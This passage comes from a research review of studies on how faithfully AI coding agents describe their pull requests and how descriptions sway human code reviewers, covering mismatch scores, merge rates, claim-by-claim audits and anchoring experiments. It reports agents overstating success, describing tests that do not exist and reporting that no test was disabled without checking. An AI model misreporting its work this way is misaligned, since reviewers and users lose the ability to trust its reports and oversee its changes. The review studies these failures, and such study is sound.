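score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type
```

Gong and colleagues treated any score below 0.61 as a serious inconsistency, which flagged 406 PRs (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

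The weights largely determine which errors the score can detect. Suppose a description mentions new tests but the PR changes no test file. If the file-type check gives 0 and the other two give 1, the total is 0.60, just low enough to flag the PR. If a description instead leaves out most of a large change, so that only the scope check gives 0, the total is 0.70 and the PR passes. An omission is therefore flagged only if another check also finds a problem. The description with the reversed timeout could score 1.

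The researchers also sorted 432 mismatched PRs by hand. They found phantom changes in 45.4%, understated scope (their term for omissions) in 22.0% and placeholder text in 18.8%. Phantom changes accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. Understated scope was the most common problem for Cursor (52.8%), Devin (41.0%) and Codex (41.9%), though placeholder text accounted for nearly as many of Codex's mismatches (39.8%).

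The researchers found the 432 mismatches by reading 974 PRs, 374 of which they chose because the score had flagged them. If the score is better at finding phantom tests than omissions, phantom changes would be overrepresented in the sample, so the percentages don't show that phantom changes are twice as common as omissions.

### Testing the 1.7%

To check the score, two of the researchers read 600 PRs and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their labels agreed closely (kappa 0.892). For the 1.7% figure, they counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned, so a description with one false sentence among several true ones might have been counted as aligned.

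The score's precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548. Together with the results for two other methods, these figures imply that the 600 PRs included 42 misaligned ones. The score flagged 23 of them, missed 19 and raised eight false alarms. The obvious correction is to remove the false alarms from the 406 and add the missed cases:

```
406 × 0.742 ≈ 301 flagged PRs that are really misaligned
301 ÷ 0.548 ≈ 550 misaligned PRs in total
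550 ÷ 23,247 ≈ 2.4%
```

The score's recall is hard to interpret because the 600 PRs weren't a simple random sample. The researchers spread them across agents, kinds of task and ranges of score, which is a sensible way to test a score. But flagged PRs made up about 5% of the sample, three times their share of the full set, and that excess makes the score appear to miss less than it does.

Extrapolating from the sample's unflagged PRs gives a much higher figure. Of those 569 PRs, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If that rate held for all 22,841 unflagged PRs, the score would have missed about 760, and the total would be about 1,060, or 4.6%. This is probably too high, since the sample may also contain too many PRs that scored only slightly above the cutoff. The true share of clearly misaligned descriptions is perhaps between 1.3% (if the score missed none) and 5%. The sample has only 42 misaligned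 PRs, too few to narrow that range much. The researchers also used these labels to choose the cutoff of 0.61, which tends to inflate the precision and recall.

The choice of method matters more than any of these corrections. When Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with code using embeddings instead, they flagged 60% of all PRs. In the labelled sample, only about one in twelve of the embedding method's flags was correct, so the 60% figure doesn't show that most descriptions are wrong.

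### Whether bad descriptions cause rejections

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged PRs and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues conclude that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause. The breakdown by agent seems to weaken that conclusion.

| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Merged, flagged / others | Mean hours to merge, flagged / others |
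|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 3.4% / 59.4% | 24.0 / 70.2 |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 67.7% / 73.3% | 28.9 / 23.1 |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 50.0% / 69.3% | 6.1 / 31.4 |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 62.5% / 87.2% | 38.6 / 5.7 |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 45.5% / 58.3% | 14.4 / 21.8 |
| All | 23,247 | 406 | 28.3% / 80.0% | 55.8 / 16.0 |

Copilot wrote 12% of the PRs but 58% of the flagged ones, and only eight of its 234 flagged PRs were merged. Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% for flagged PRs and 82% for the rest, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 52. Codex accounts for most of the remaining evidence. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code could easily be due to chance.

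Copilot's results may be due to how early it opens PRs. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that 99% of the Copilot PRs that eventually contained tests had no changed files when Copilot opened them. A description written at that point can only state a plan. If the agent then fails, or the person who assigned the task loses interest, somebody closes the PR with the plan still in its description. In the data this looks like a phantom change followed by a rejection, even if no reviewer was misled.

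Phantom changes dominate Copilot's mismatches, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Gong and colleagues' advice to reviewers also fits, because it includes looking for empty diffs, labels such as "WIP" (work in progress) or "Failed", and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". They don't report how many flagged PRs had these signs.

They ran a regression that controlled for the amount of changed code, the number of files, the kind of task and the agent. Flagged PRs were still less likely to merge, and took longer when they did, so Copilot's large share can't fully explain the difference. But the regression didn't account for whether the agent had finished. Controlling for size helps only partly, since an abandoned PR with half of its planned edits can look like a small complete one. A better test would include only PRs that someone had marked as ready for review. GitHub records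 this step, and 96% of the Copilot PRs with tests had either that mark or a request for a review.

Review activity is also slightly more consistent with the flagged PRs being unfinished than with their descriptions misleading reviewers. Flagged PRs received an average of 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 for the others. The differences are small, but reviewers struggling to reconcile false descriptions with the code would probably have discussed the PRs more.

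The result for merge times is weaker still. Flagged PRs took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, against 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as around 40 wasted hours per PR, but it measures how long the PRs were open, not how long anyone worked on them. Copilot's flagged PRs merged faster than its others, though there were only eight of them. Three very slow PRs also raise the overall average. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged PRs that merged, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours, so the other three must have averaged roughly five weeks.

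Merging is weak evidence that anyone approved a PR's description. Haque and colleagues found that half of the closed Codex PRs were open for about two minutes or less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agentic PRs in AIDev's smaller set, though some maintainers may have read the change without leaving a comment.

### Agents compared with people

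Gong and colleagues scored no human PRs, so their results can't show whether agents describe changes less accurately than people do. Two other studies from 2026 compare agents with people, but both rely on similarity measures.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared the descriptions of 24,014 merged agentic PRs and 5,081 merged human PRs with their diffs. It measured similarity by counting shared words, with more weight on rarer ones, and by using two embedding models trained on code, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb) sampled 647 agentic and 571 human PRs, including unmerged ones. It used the two similarity measures described earlier and had GPT-4o rate the commit messages.

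| What the researchers compared | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Description and diff, shared words (mean) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Description and diff, CodeBERT (mean) | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Description and diff, GraphCodeBERT (mean) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Commit message and message generated from the diff (median) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Description and commit messages (median) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o's rating of commit messages, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 2 |

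Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' PR descriptions are generally coherent with the code and might be good enough to generate release notes. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits better than people do but are worse at summarising a whole PR. Only Ogenrwot and Businge compared the PR descriptions with the code, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

There is little evidence that agents are weak at summarising PRs. It rests on a score difference of 0.02, and the descriptions were scored against commit messages, which may themselves be incomplete or false. A description copied from the commit messages would score very highly, while a detailed and accurate one could score lower if the agent's commit message was terse. The median agentic PR in the study also had only one commit, so in most cases there was nothing to combine.

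Pham and Ghaleb found that the best predictor of a high score was the length of the commit messages, with 13 words or more favouring one. They take this as a sign that agents rely on individual commits instead of considering the whole change. It could also be that a longer commit message offers more text for the description to match.

A CodeBERT score of 0.94 is less impressive given that no agentic PR scored below 0.72 and no human PR scored below 0.63. Ogenrwot and Businge don't report how descriptions scored when paired with diffs from unrelated PRs. If a random diff typically scored 0.90, 0.94 would be very little evidence that a description matched its diff. Their sample also included only merged PRs, so it excluded nearly all of the Copilot PRs that Gong and colleagues flagged.

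### Why similar meaning isn't truth

Researchers treat an embedding as a direction in space, and usually measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, a and b:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The result is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The model learns to give similar directions to texts about similar subjects. "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" and "Lower the report timeout from 60 to 30 seconds" are about the same subject in almost the same words, so both should be close to a diff that changes the timeout, even though only one of them describes it correctly.

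Ogenrwot and Businge made this problem worse by removing the file names from the diffs, along with the plus and minus signs at the start of each line. For the invented timeout change, the embedding model would receive one line with a timeout of 30 and another with a timeout of 60, and only their order would suggest which was new. It would also receive the deleted log instruction with nothing to mark it as deleted. A description that presented the log line as a new feature could score about as well as an accurate one.

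Phantom tests might lower the similarity a little, since the words "add tests" have no counterpart in the diff. But an accurate explanation of why the timeout changed has no counterpart there either and could lower it just as much, so no cutoff can reliably separate the two cases. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the embedding method caught 33 of the 42 misaligned PRs in the labelled sample, more than their main score did, but raised about 365 false alarms.

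### Checking an agent's claims one by one

A more reliable approach is to split an agent's text into separate claims and check each one against the evidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* for the reports that agents give users in chat. They took the reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done before writing it.

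A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels, so there is no measure of how often two people labelling independently would have agreed.

Yang and colleagues reached a clear verdict on 2,356 claims in 409 of the agents' reports, and their published results imply that about 480 (20%) were unfaithful. If errors at that rate were spread at random, nearly three-quarters of the reports would contain at least one. Only about a third did, because the errors cluster. Fifty-seven reports had three or more unfaithful claims, and 273 had none.

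The 37% for chat reports can't be compared directly with the 1.7% for PR descriptions. A report counted as unfaithful if it contained even one unsupported claim, whereas Gong and colleagues counted only descriptions that were misaligned overall. Chat reports may also make claims about commands and events that PR descriptions leave out. Still, an agent often writes both from the same session, so some of the same errors probably appear in the PR description. A score based on file types and length would miss most of these errors.

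In a separate part of the study, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. A claim could belong to more than one category.

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the work to a branch that the PR did not use |
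| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent wrote "All clean" about a code check whose saved output showed only that the check had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent named one component as the cause of silent audio without any test that isolated it |
| Evidence from the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% | An agent wrote that a fix was "already on that PR", which had merged more than an hour before the fix existed |

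Many of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the tests had passed and the agent had pushed a commit, so a user who checked only those two facts would have believed the report. The percentages cover only errors that users noticed. Overstated success may be so common here partly because users find out quickly when something doesn't work, while a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for much longer.

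*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), the only other paper in this group with a claim-by-claim check, covers ten fixes that agents in one system said they had made. It reports that for four of them, the named code either did not exist or was not used where the agents said it was. Ten claims from one system are too few to support a general rate.

### Claims about tests

Many projects tell coding agents to mention tests in PR descriptions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the files in which projects leave instructions for agents. The most common requirement for PR descriptions was a test plan or other evidence of checking, at 27.2%. Only 12.9% required the motivation for the change. An agent that follows a testing requirement has to write something about testing, even if it has done little.

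The easiest claim to check is that a PR adds tests, since the new test files appear in the diff. Most researchers have counted these files without comparing them with the PR's description. Haque and colleagues found that the share of agentic PRs that added or modified test files rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a similar share, 49.6%, for agentic Java and Python PRs that changed the program's code. People may include tests less often than agents do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in a typical repository, the share of PRs with tests is about nine percentage points higher when an agent is involved than when a person writes a PR of the same size.

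These counts show that agents write many tests, but not how often they describe tests that are missing. AIDev, in which a language model labelled each PR by purpose, offers a rough clue. Among PRs labelled "test", the share that touched a test file ranged from 67% for Claude Code to 94% for Codex. Haque and colleagues checked some of the exceptions by hand. About a third changed no files, which again suggests unfinished work. Another third changed only documentation or settings, and the rest contained tests that the researchers' file-name rules had missed. So only some of the exceptions could be phantom tests.

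A claim that the tests passed is harder to check, because a diff doesn't record what the agent ran. The reader needs the session log or the results of the project's own automated tests. Even a true claim can be misleading. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plug-in that had been hanging when the program started. The plug-in passed a test in 19 milliseconds, and the agent wrote that it should now start normally. But the test had used a stand-in for the real program, and the plug-in still hung when the user tried it with the real one.

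A passing result can also hide a test that no longer runs. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a scripted exercise in which a colleague switches off a failing test and mentions only that she has added a small diagnostics file. The test results went from 12 passed and one failed to 12 passed. The language model gpt-oss-120b ran the tests and told the team that no test was disabled, without opening the file that disabled one. "12 tests passed" would have been true in a PR description but would have left out the disabled test. This is one example with one model, so it shows how such an error can happen but not how often it does.

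The most ambitious claim is that the tests show the change works. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) point out in *All Smoke, No Alarm* that a test file can run code without checking the result. Such a test fails if the code crashes but passes if the code returns the wrong answer. An agent that tested the new timeout by calling `fetch_report` and ignoring the result could truthfully write that it had added a passing test for the change, even if the timeout were still 30 seconds.

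Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure whether the evidence in a PR suits the change it makes. They compared 1,454 pairs of agentic and human PRs from the same projects, using a language model to judge three kinds of evidence. For the fourth, unit tests, which check small pieces of code, they used a fixed rule based only on the files, not the description. On all four measures, agents left changes without matching evidence less often than people did, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, although one difference was not statistically significant.

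Dautovi and Wu then adjusted for the size of the PR, whether it linked to an issue and whether it included tests. This removed 34% to 60% of the agents' advantage, and for unit tests the remaining difference was compatible with zero. They conclude that a model's judgement partly reflects how a PR is presented rather than the checking behind it. That is plausible, since agents may fill in descriptions more thoroughly. But the unit-test result only weakly supports this conclusion, because the rule counts tests in the PR, so adjusting for whether a PR includes tests removes much of what the rule measures.

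The language model's judgements were also unreliable. The system as a whole agreed with human labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, but the researchers had required at least 80%. Two human raters who labelled the same 25 PRs also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.154.

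## Experiments on how a description steers a reviewer

A description could influence a code review through anchoring or priming. In anchoring, people who start from a given number or opinion adjust it too little when forming their own. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 65 typically guessed 45%, while those who saw it stop at 10 typically guessed 25%. In priming, something people have just read directs their attention to some things and away from others.

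Suppose a reviewer reads "Minor clean-up: raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" above a diff that also deletes a log line. The words "minor clean-up" could anchor the reviewer by making the whole change seem safe, so that they might notice the deletion and still think it harmless. The mention of the timeout could prime the reviewer to check that line and never notice the deleted one. Researchers therefore need to measure both what reviewers find and how they judge it.

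### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the accuracy of a commit message or PR description and measured how human reviewers responded, or to have compared reviews of the same change with and without a description. Pirouzkhah and colleagues write that no one had systematically investigated the role of descriptions, and their own study used past PRs and a survey. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, reviewers saw a title but no description.

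The experiment would not be hard to design, but it would need many reviewers. Researchers could plant a bug in one part of a change and randomly give each reviewer no description, a complete one, one that omits the part with the bug, or one that describes that part incorrectly. If 60% of reviewers found the bug with the complete description and 40% with the partial one, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 95 reviewers per group, or nearly 400 across all four groups. The most similar experiments on finding faults had 85 and 29 participants.

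The existing evidence comes from experiments that varied something other than the description, such as a difficulty score, a colleague's comment, a machine-written review or the author's name.

### Stated opinions and reviewers' ratings

The clearest evidence of anchoring among programmers concerns how difficult code seems. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed 43 master's students three Java methods, each with a made-up "understandability" score on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). About half the students saw a 4 beside every method, and the rest saw an 8. The students then gave the methods their own ratings.

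Students who saw a 4 gave an average rating of 5.1, and those who saw an 8 gave 6.9. The made-up scores differed by four points and the average ratings by 1.8, nearly half as much. The effect was large (d = −1.29, meaning the group averages were 1.29 standard deviations apart), but the students had some reason to trust the score. During the introduction, they had seen an easy example correctly scored low and a hard one correctly scored high. A reviewer who has found an agent's first few descriptions accurate might similarly come to trust the later ones.

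The students' understanding of the code did not measurably change. They had to work out what each method returned for five inputs, and what it should have returned according to its documentation. Both groups averaged 0.37 on a measure that combined speed and correctness, where 1 is perfect. With only 43 students, a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The task also required them to follow the code closely, whereas a reviewer who believes a change is simple can skim it.

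This part of the experiment resembles checking a description against a diff, because the researchers warned the students that the code might not do what its documentation said. But all the students saw the same documentation, so the results don't show how they would have done with more accurate documentation or none.

*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022), a larger follow-up, moved the score to a text that participants read before seeing the code, which is closer to how reviewers encounter a PR description. The 256 participants were 206 students and 50 professionals, six of them researchers. Some read that an expert system had rated the code's difficulty 3 out of 10, some read that it had rated it 8, and the rest read no rating. Each participant then rated one of two Java methods from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). The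 averages below combine students and professionals.

| Rating in the text | Easier method | Harder method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 10 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| None | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 8 out of 10 | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The text had a statistically significant effect, but a much smaller one than the difficulty of the code itself (standardised coefficients of 0.165 and 0.418). Ratings of the harder method rose with the number in the text, as anchoring would predict. For the easier method, people who had read no rating gave the highest scores, so reading the 8 did not make the code seem harder. The effect may depend on the code being difficult enough to leave people unsure, although the researchers found no significant difference in the effect between the two methods.

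They also conclude that the text influenced students and professionals equally. The evidence is weak because only 50 professionals took part, and just two of them rated the easier method after reading the 8.

Both experiments make it plausible that words such as "simple refactoring" at the top of a description affect how a reviewer feels about the code. Participants did not approve or reject changes in either experiment, and those in the second were told that the code had no bugs. A reviewer anchored by such words might approve sooner, which could partly explain why PRs with generated descriptions are merged faster, but neither experiment tested this.

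There is some evidence that anchoring can affect the quality of work as well as opinions. Both papers cite an experiment by Allen and Parsons on writing database queries. Developers who modified an existing query finished faster than those who started from scratch, but their queries were less accurate and they were more overconfident. Modifying a query is closer to editing a generated commit message than to reviewing one, so this result applies more to authors who accept a model's draft.

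### A comparison from scientific peer review

Anchoring doesn't appear in every kind of review. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which 108 computer science researchers each reviewed the same invented paper. Liu and colleagues expected reviewers to stick too closely to their first scores after learning that those scores rested on a mistake, but the trial did not show this effect.

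Half of the reviewers saw an animated chart in which the paper's method improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.63. The other half saw the chart frozen at its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working animation and invited them to revise. If they were anchored, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the reviewers who had seen the correct chart from the start.

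| | Frozen chart, first score | Frozen chart, after correction | Correct chart throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the paper's claims (out of 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The trial found no significant evidence of anchoring (p = 0.61 on both scores). The result for the evidence score is fairly convincing, because the frozen chart had clearly lowered that score and the correction removed the whole gap. The result for the overall score is weaker, because the frozen chart had lowered it only a little and the confidence interval after the correction includes a gap as large as the original.

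The trial suggests that reviewers can abandon a false first impression when someone plainly shows them it was wrong. Code reviewers usually have nobody to do this. If a description says that a change lowers the timeout when it actually raises it, the reviewer has to find the mistake in the diff, and a reviewer who trusts the description may not look. The scientists also formed their first impressions by reading the paper themselves, whereas a PR description gives the reviewer someone else's account.

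Research on how scientists respond to other people's opinions is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing the scores of invented colleagues. They also cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference that found no sign of reviewers following whoever spoke first in a discussion. Changing a score doesn't necessarily show bias, since a colleague's opinion can be useful information.

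### Where reviewers look

The best evidence that text can direct attention comes from Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They asked 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience to review small Java or Python programs, in which the researchers had planted problems ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers completed 72 reviews, divided equally among three conditions:

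- **No help:** they received only the program.
- **A real machine-written review:** they received comments from ChatGPT Plus, which used GPT-4 at the time.
- **A perfect review:** they received comments that covered every planted problem. The researchers had written these and used ChatGPT to rephrase them, but told the developers that the review was automatic.

Developers who worked without help commented on widely varying parts of the code. Those who started from a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned, whether it was the real one or the perfect one. Developers given ChatGPT's review kept, on average, 89% of the problems it reported. They reported more minor problems than developers who had no help, but not a greater number of serious ones.

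The perfect review was helpful by design, since it pointed to every planted problem. ChatGPT's review was risky because developers had less reason to examine the code containing any serious problem it missed. A PR description that omits a change might similarly give reviewers less reason to examine that change.

However, a PR description could affect a reviewer more or less strongly than another review does. A review lists suspected faults, so a developer who agrees with one can copy it into their own review, which may explain some of the overlap in locations. A PR description mostly presents changes as finished and correct, so it gives the reviewer no faults to copy but might encourage less checking. The developers also reviewed whole programs rather than diffs. Changed lines stand out in a diff, so a reviewer needs less guidance to find them, at least when the diff is short.

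Neither kind of review saved time, and developers were no more confident in their work. Even with the perfect review, they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. The lack of time savings is somewhat reassuring, since reviewers who accepted the text blindly should have finished sooner. It also suggests that a detailed description won't necessarily make reviewing faster if people check it properly.

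A current model would probably find more of the serious problems than GPT-4 did. But developers might still concentrate on the places mentioned in the review, because those with the perfect review did too.

### When a pointer helps

A correct description could improve reviews by showing people what to check. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested a similar idea in *Primers or Reminders?* with 85 developers, 73% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each developer reviewed one of two code changes, each with three planted bugs. Some saw a comment that appeared to come from an earlier reviewer and correctly pointed out one of the bugs. Of the other two bugs, one was of the same type and one was of a different type.

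In the first change, the comment was about a "null" value, which in Java marks a missing object and can crash a program that tries to use it. The value was an input to the method, and reviewers seldom check such inputs because they assume the calling code already has.

| Bug in the first change | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Second missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
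| Bug of a different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The comment made developers about five times as likely to find the second missing check. Those who found it realised that the comment had helped, and 80% of them said it had influenced them very or extremely strongly. In the second change, the comment pointed out a kind of bug that reviewers normally look for, and it made no detectable difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise forget, without distracting them from other bugs.

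The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. Developers who saw the comment were 15 percentage points less likely to find the bug of a different type. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.275), but with 38 people the experiment could easily have missed a real distraction. The odds ratio of 0.43 has a confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.00, which is compatible with anything from a severe distraction to a modest benefit.

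The developers also took a psychological test that flashed words containing the letter T and then asked how common the letter was. About 70% showed the expected bias towards T, but the review comments had no detectable harmful effect on the same group. A general tendency to be swayed by recent examples is therefore a poor guide to how someone will review code.

For PR descriptions, the result suggests that specific warnings would help most. "The timeout can now be left empty" might prompt a reviewer to check what happens when it is empty, whereas "raise the report timeout" describes something the reviewer would have looked at anyway. Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that PRs that included a request for a particular kind of feedback received more comments. This fits the idea, though it can't be established from their data that the request was the cause.

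The experiment used only a true comment about a real fault. A false assurance, such as "all inputs are checked for null", might instead discourage reviewers from looking. An author is also less likely than an independent reviewer to point out a weakness in the change, particularly if the author is an agent that hasn't noticed it. So a correct description probably helps most when it identifies something uncertain or easily forgotten, which many descriptions don't do.

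### Names, labels and eye movements

Reviewers also pay attention to who wrote a change. Alebachew and Brown (2024), in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review*, describe an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Ford and colleagues, which found that people looked at the contributor's picture, display name and past contributions more than they later reported. If people also misjudge how much they look at descriptions, surveys that ask them about this will be unreliable.

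In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues changed the stated author of a pull request while keeping the code the same. Reviewers were more likely to reject the pull request if they believed that a woman or an automated bug-fixing program had written it than if they believed a man had. Both male and female reviewers were harsher when they believed the author was a woman, yet they said that gender had not affected their decisions. They admitted to a bias against machine-written code, and some justified it by saying the code was too complex or hard to understand, although people had written all of the code.

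This is good evidence that information beside the code can change a decision about it, which the experiments on difficulty ratings did not test. It also suggests knowing an agent wrote a change might make reviewers more critical, which could offset some of the influence of a persuasive description. But the experiment predates today's coding agents, and attitudes may have changed since programmers began using them every day. An author's name also gives no information about what the code does, so it can't direct a reviewer to a particular line.

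*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports a newer eye-tracking experiment on labels. Participants reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, in which the researchers had planted faults. Each file was a separate pull request, and participants had up to ten minutes to review it. Some sections of code were labelled as generated by "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool, while other participants saw the same sections without the label. As the title indicates, people spent more time on labelled code but scrutinised it about as closely, so the label doesn't seem to have made them careless.

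One published example of the label also includes the prompt that supposedly produced the code, a request to convert some data to a standard text format. A participant who saw this label therefore knew what the code was meant to do, much as a reader of a PR description would. This comes close to comparing code with and without a description, but these participants were also told that a machine had written the code, so any difference in reading time could come from either piece of information. The same design could separate the two effects if some participants saw only the purpose and others saw only the tool's name.

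### Attempts to reduce the bias

Tools might be able to counter some of these effects. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) designed three additions to a code review website to address confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief) and decision fatigue (in which people who have made many decisions start to skip or rush later ones).

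- **Advice:** the website shows tips for constructive comments and an outline with headings for the problem, why it matters and a suggested solution.
- **Assistant:** a quick search finds code to include in a comment, and a button lets the reviewer ask an expert.
- **Guide:** before starting the review, the reviewer steps through notes in which the author explains why each change was made.

Three people tried early versions and five experienced developers tested the final ones. In the early tests, everyone used the guide and nobody skipped a change. Most avoided asking an expert, often because they didn't want to bother a colleague. An early form had three empty fields to encourage reviewers to think of several solutions, but they gave only one.

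The final test measured whether people found the tools pleasant and easy to use. Jetzen and colleagues suggest that the advice helps prevent confirmation bias and that the guide effectively stops fatigued reviewers from skipping changes. The results don't support either claim, because the tests had eight participants in all and no comparison group, and nobody measured fatigue or bias.

The guide is the most relevant of the three because it is a kind of description. It could make omissions visible if the website required a note for every changed section. But the author chooses which changes to explain, so a reviewer could complete the guide without reading about the deleted log line. The researchers also noted that the guide could bias the reviewer's comments. Participants wanted to write comments while using it, but the researchers refused because they wanted people to understand the whole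 change first. Reviewers must therefore read all the author's explanations before recording any opinion of their own, which seems likely to increase anchoring.

A review tool might work better if it showed the diff first and revealed the description after the reviewer had written some initial comments. In planning poker, a method for estimating how long a task will take, team members keep their estimates hidden until everyone has made one, so that nobody anchors on a colleague's number. Hiding the description at first would probably reduce anchoring in the same way, but the reviewer would start without any useful warnings it contained and might waste time working out the purpose of a large change. Showing the purpose first and the author's assurances later could be a reasonable compromise, though no one appears to have tested it.

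*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording around unchanged code can sway language models too, so giving the first review to a model wouldn't avoid the problem.

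## Surveys and case reports: who reads the code, and when agents misreport their work

Reviewers in an experiment are given the code and told to examine it, but at work they can skip it, and then the description may be all they know about the change. The available surveys and records show how often people review AI-written code, but not directly how often they read a description instead of the diff.

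### What developers say they read

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Respondents could choose more than one review method, and 56% reported inspecting diffs, 63% comparing the output with the requirements and 38% relying on automated tests.

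The 44% who didn't mention diffs may still have read the code, for example by opening the files in an editor. Comparing the output with the requirements may or may not involve reading the code, because a developer could instead run the program or check the agent's summary against the request. A developer who checked only the summary would miss anything it left out, such as the deleted log line in the timeout example.

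About 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Few people seem to routinely check whether an agent did what it claims, such as running the tests. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, though the others may have had session logs to consult.

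The true rates of careful reading may be lower, since people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. The respondents were also volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly to be credible. The survey is therefore a rough guide to how agent users work and doesn't provide a precise rate for developers in general.

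Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they reviewed code more rigorously if it was going into production than if it was internal or experimental. But in the survey, people who worked on safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve most kinds of agent action, such as running a command, without close review.

### What the review records show

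Project records don't rely on self-reports, but they show only whether someone left a review. The AIDev finding that 61% of agentic PRs had no recorded review may already be out of date. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed public GitHub projects over a longer period and found that the share of merged agentic PRs without a human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human PRs.

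The developer who had started the agent was the only person who had examined 40.1% of agentic PRs, while the equivalent figure for human PRs was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agentic PRs get more independent review than human ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More PRs could be getting a review while each review becomes less thorough.

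Many reviews now come from other agents. In projects that had both agentic and human PRs, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found a recorded review for 71% of the agentic ones, but 58% of those reviews involved only agents. So only about 30% of all agentic PRs had any recorded human review. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the PRs that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for PRs with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The rate dropped below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet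 operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

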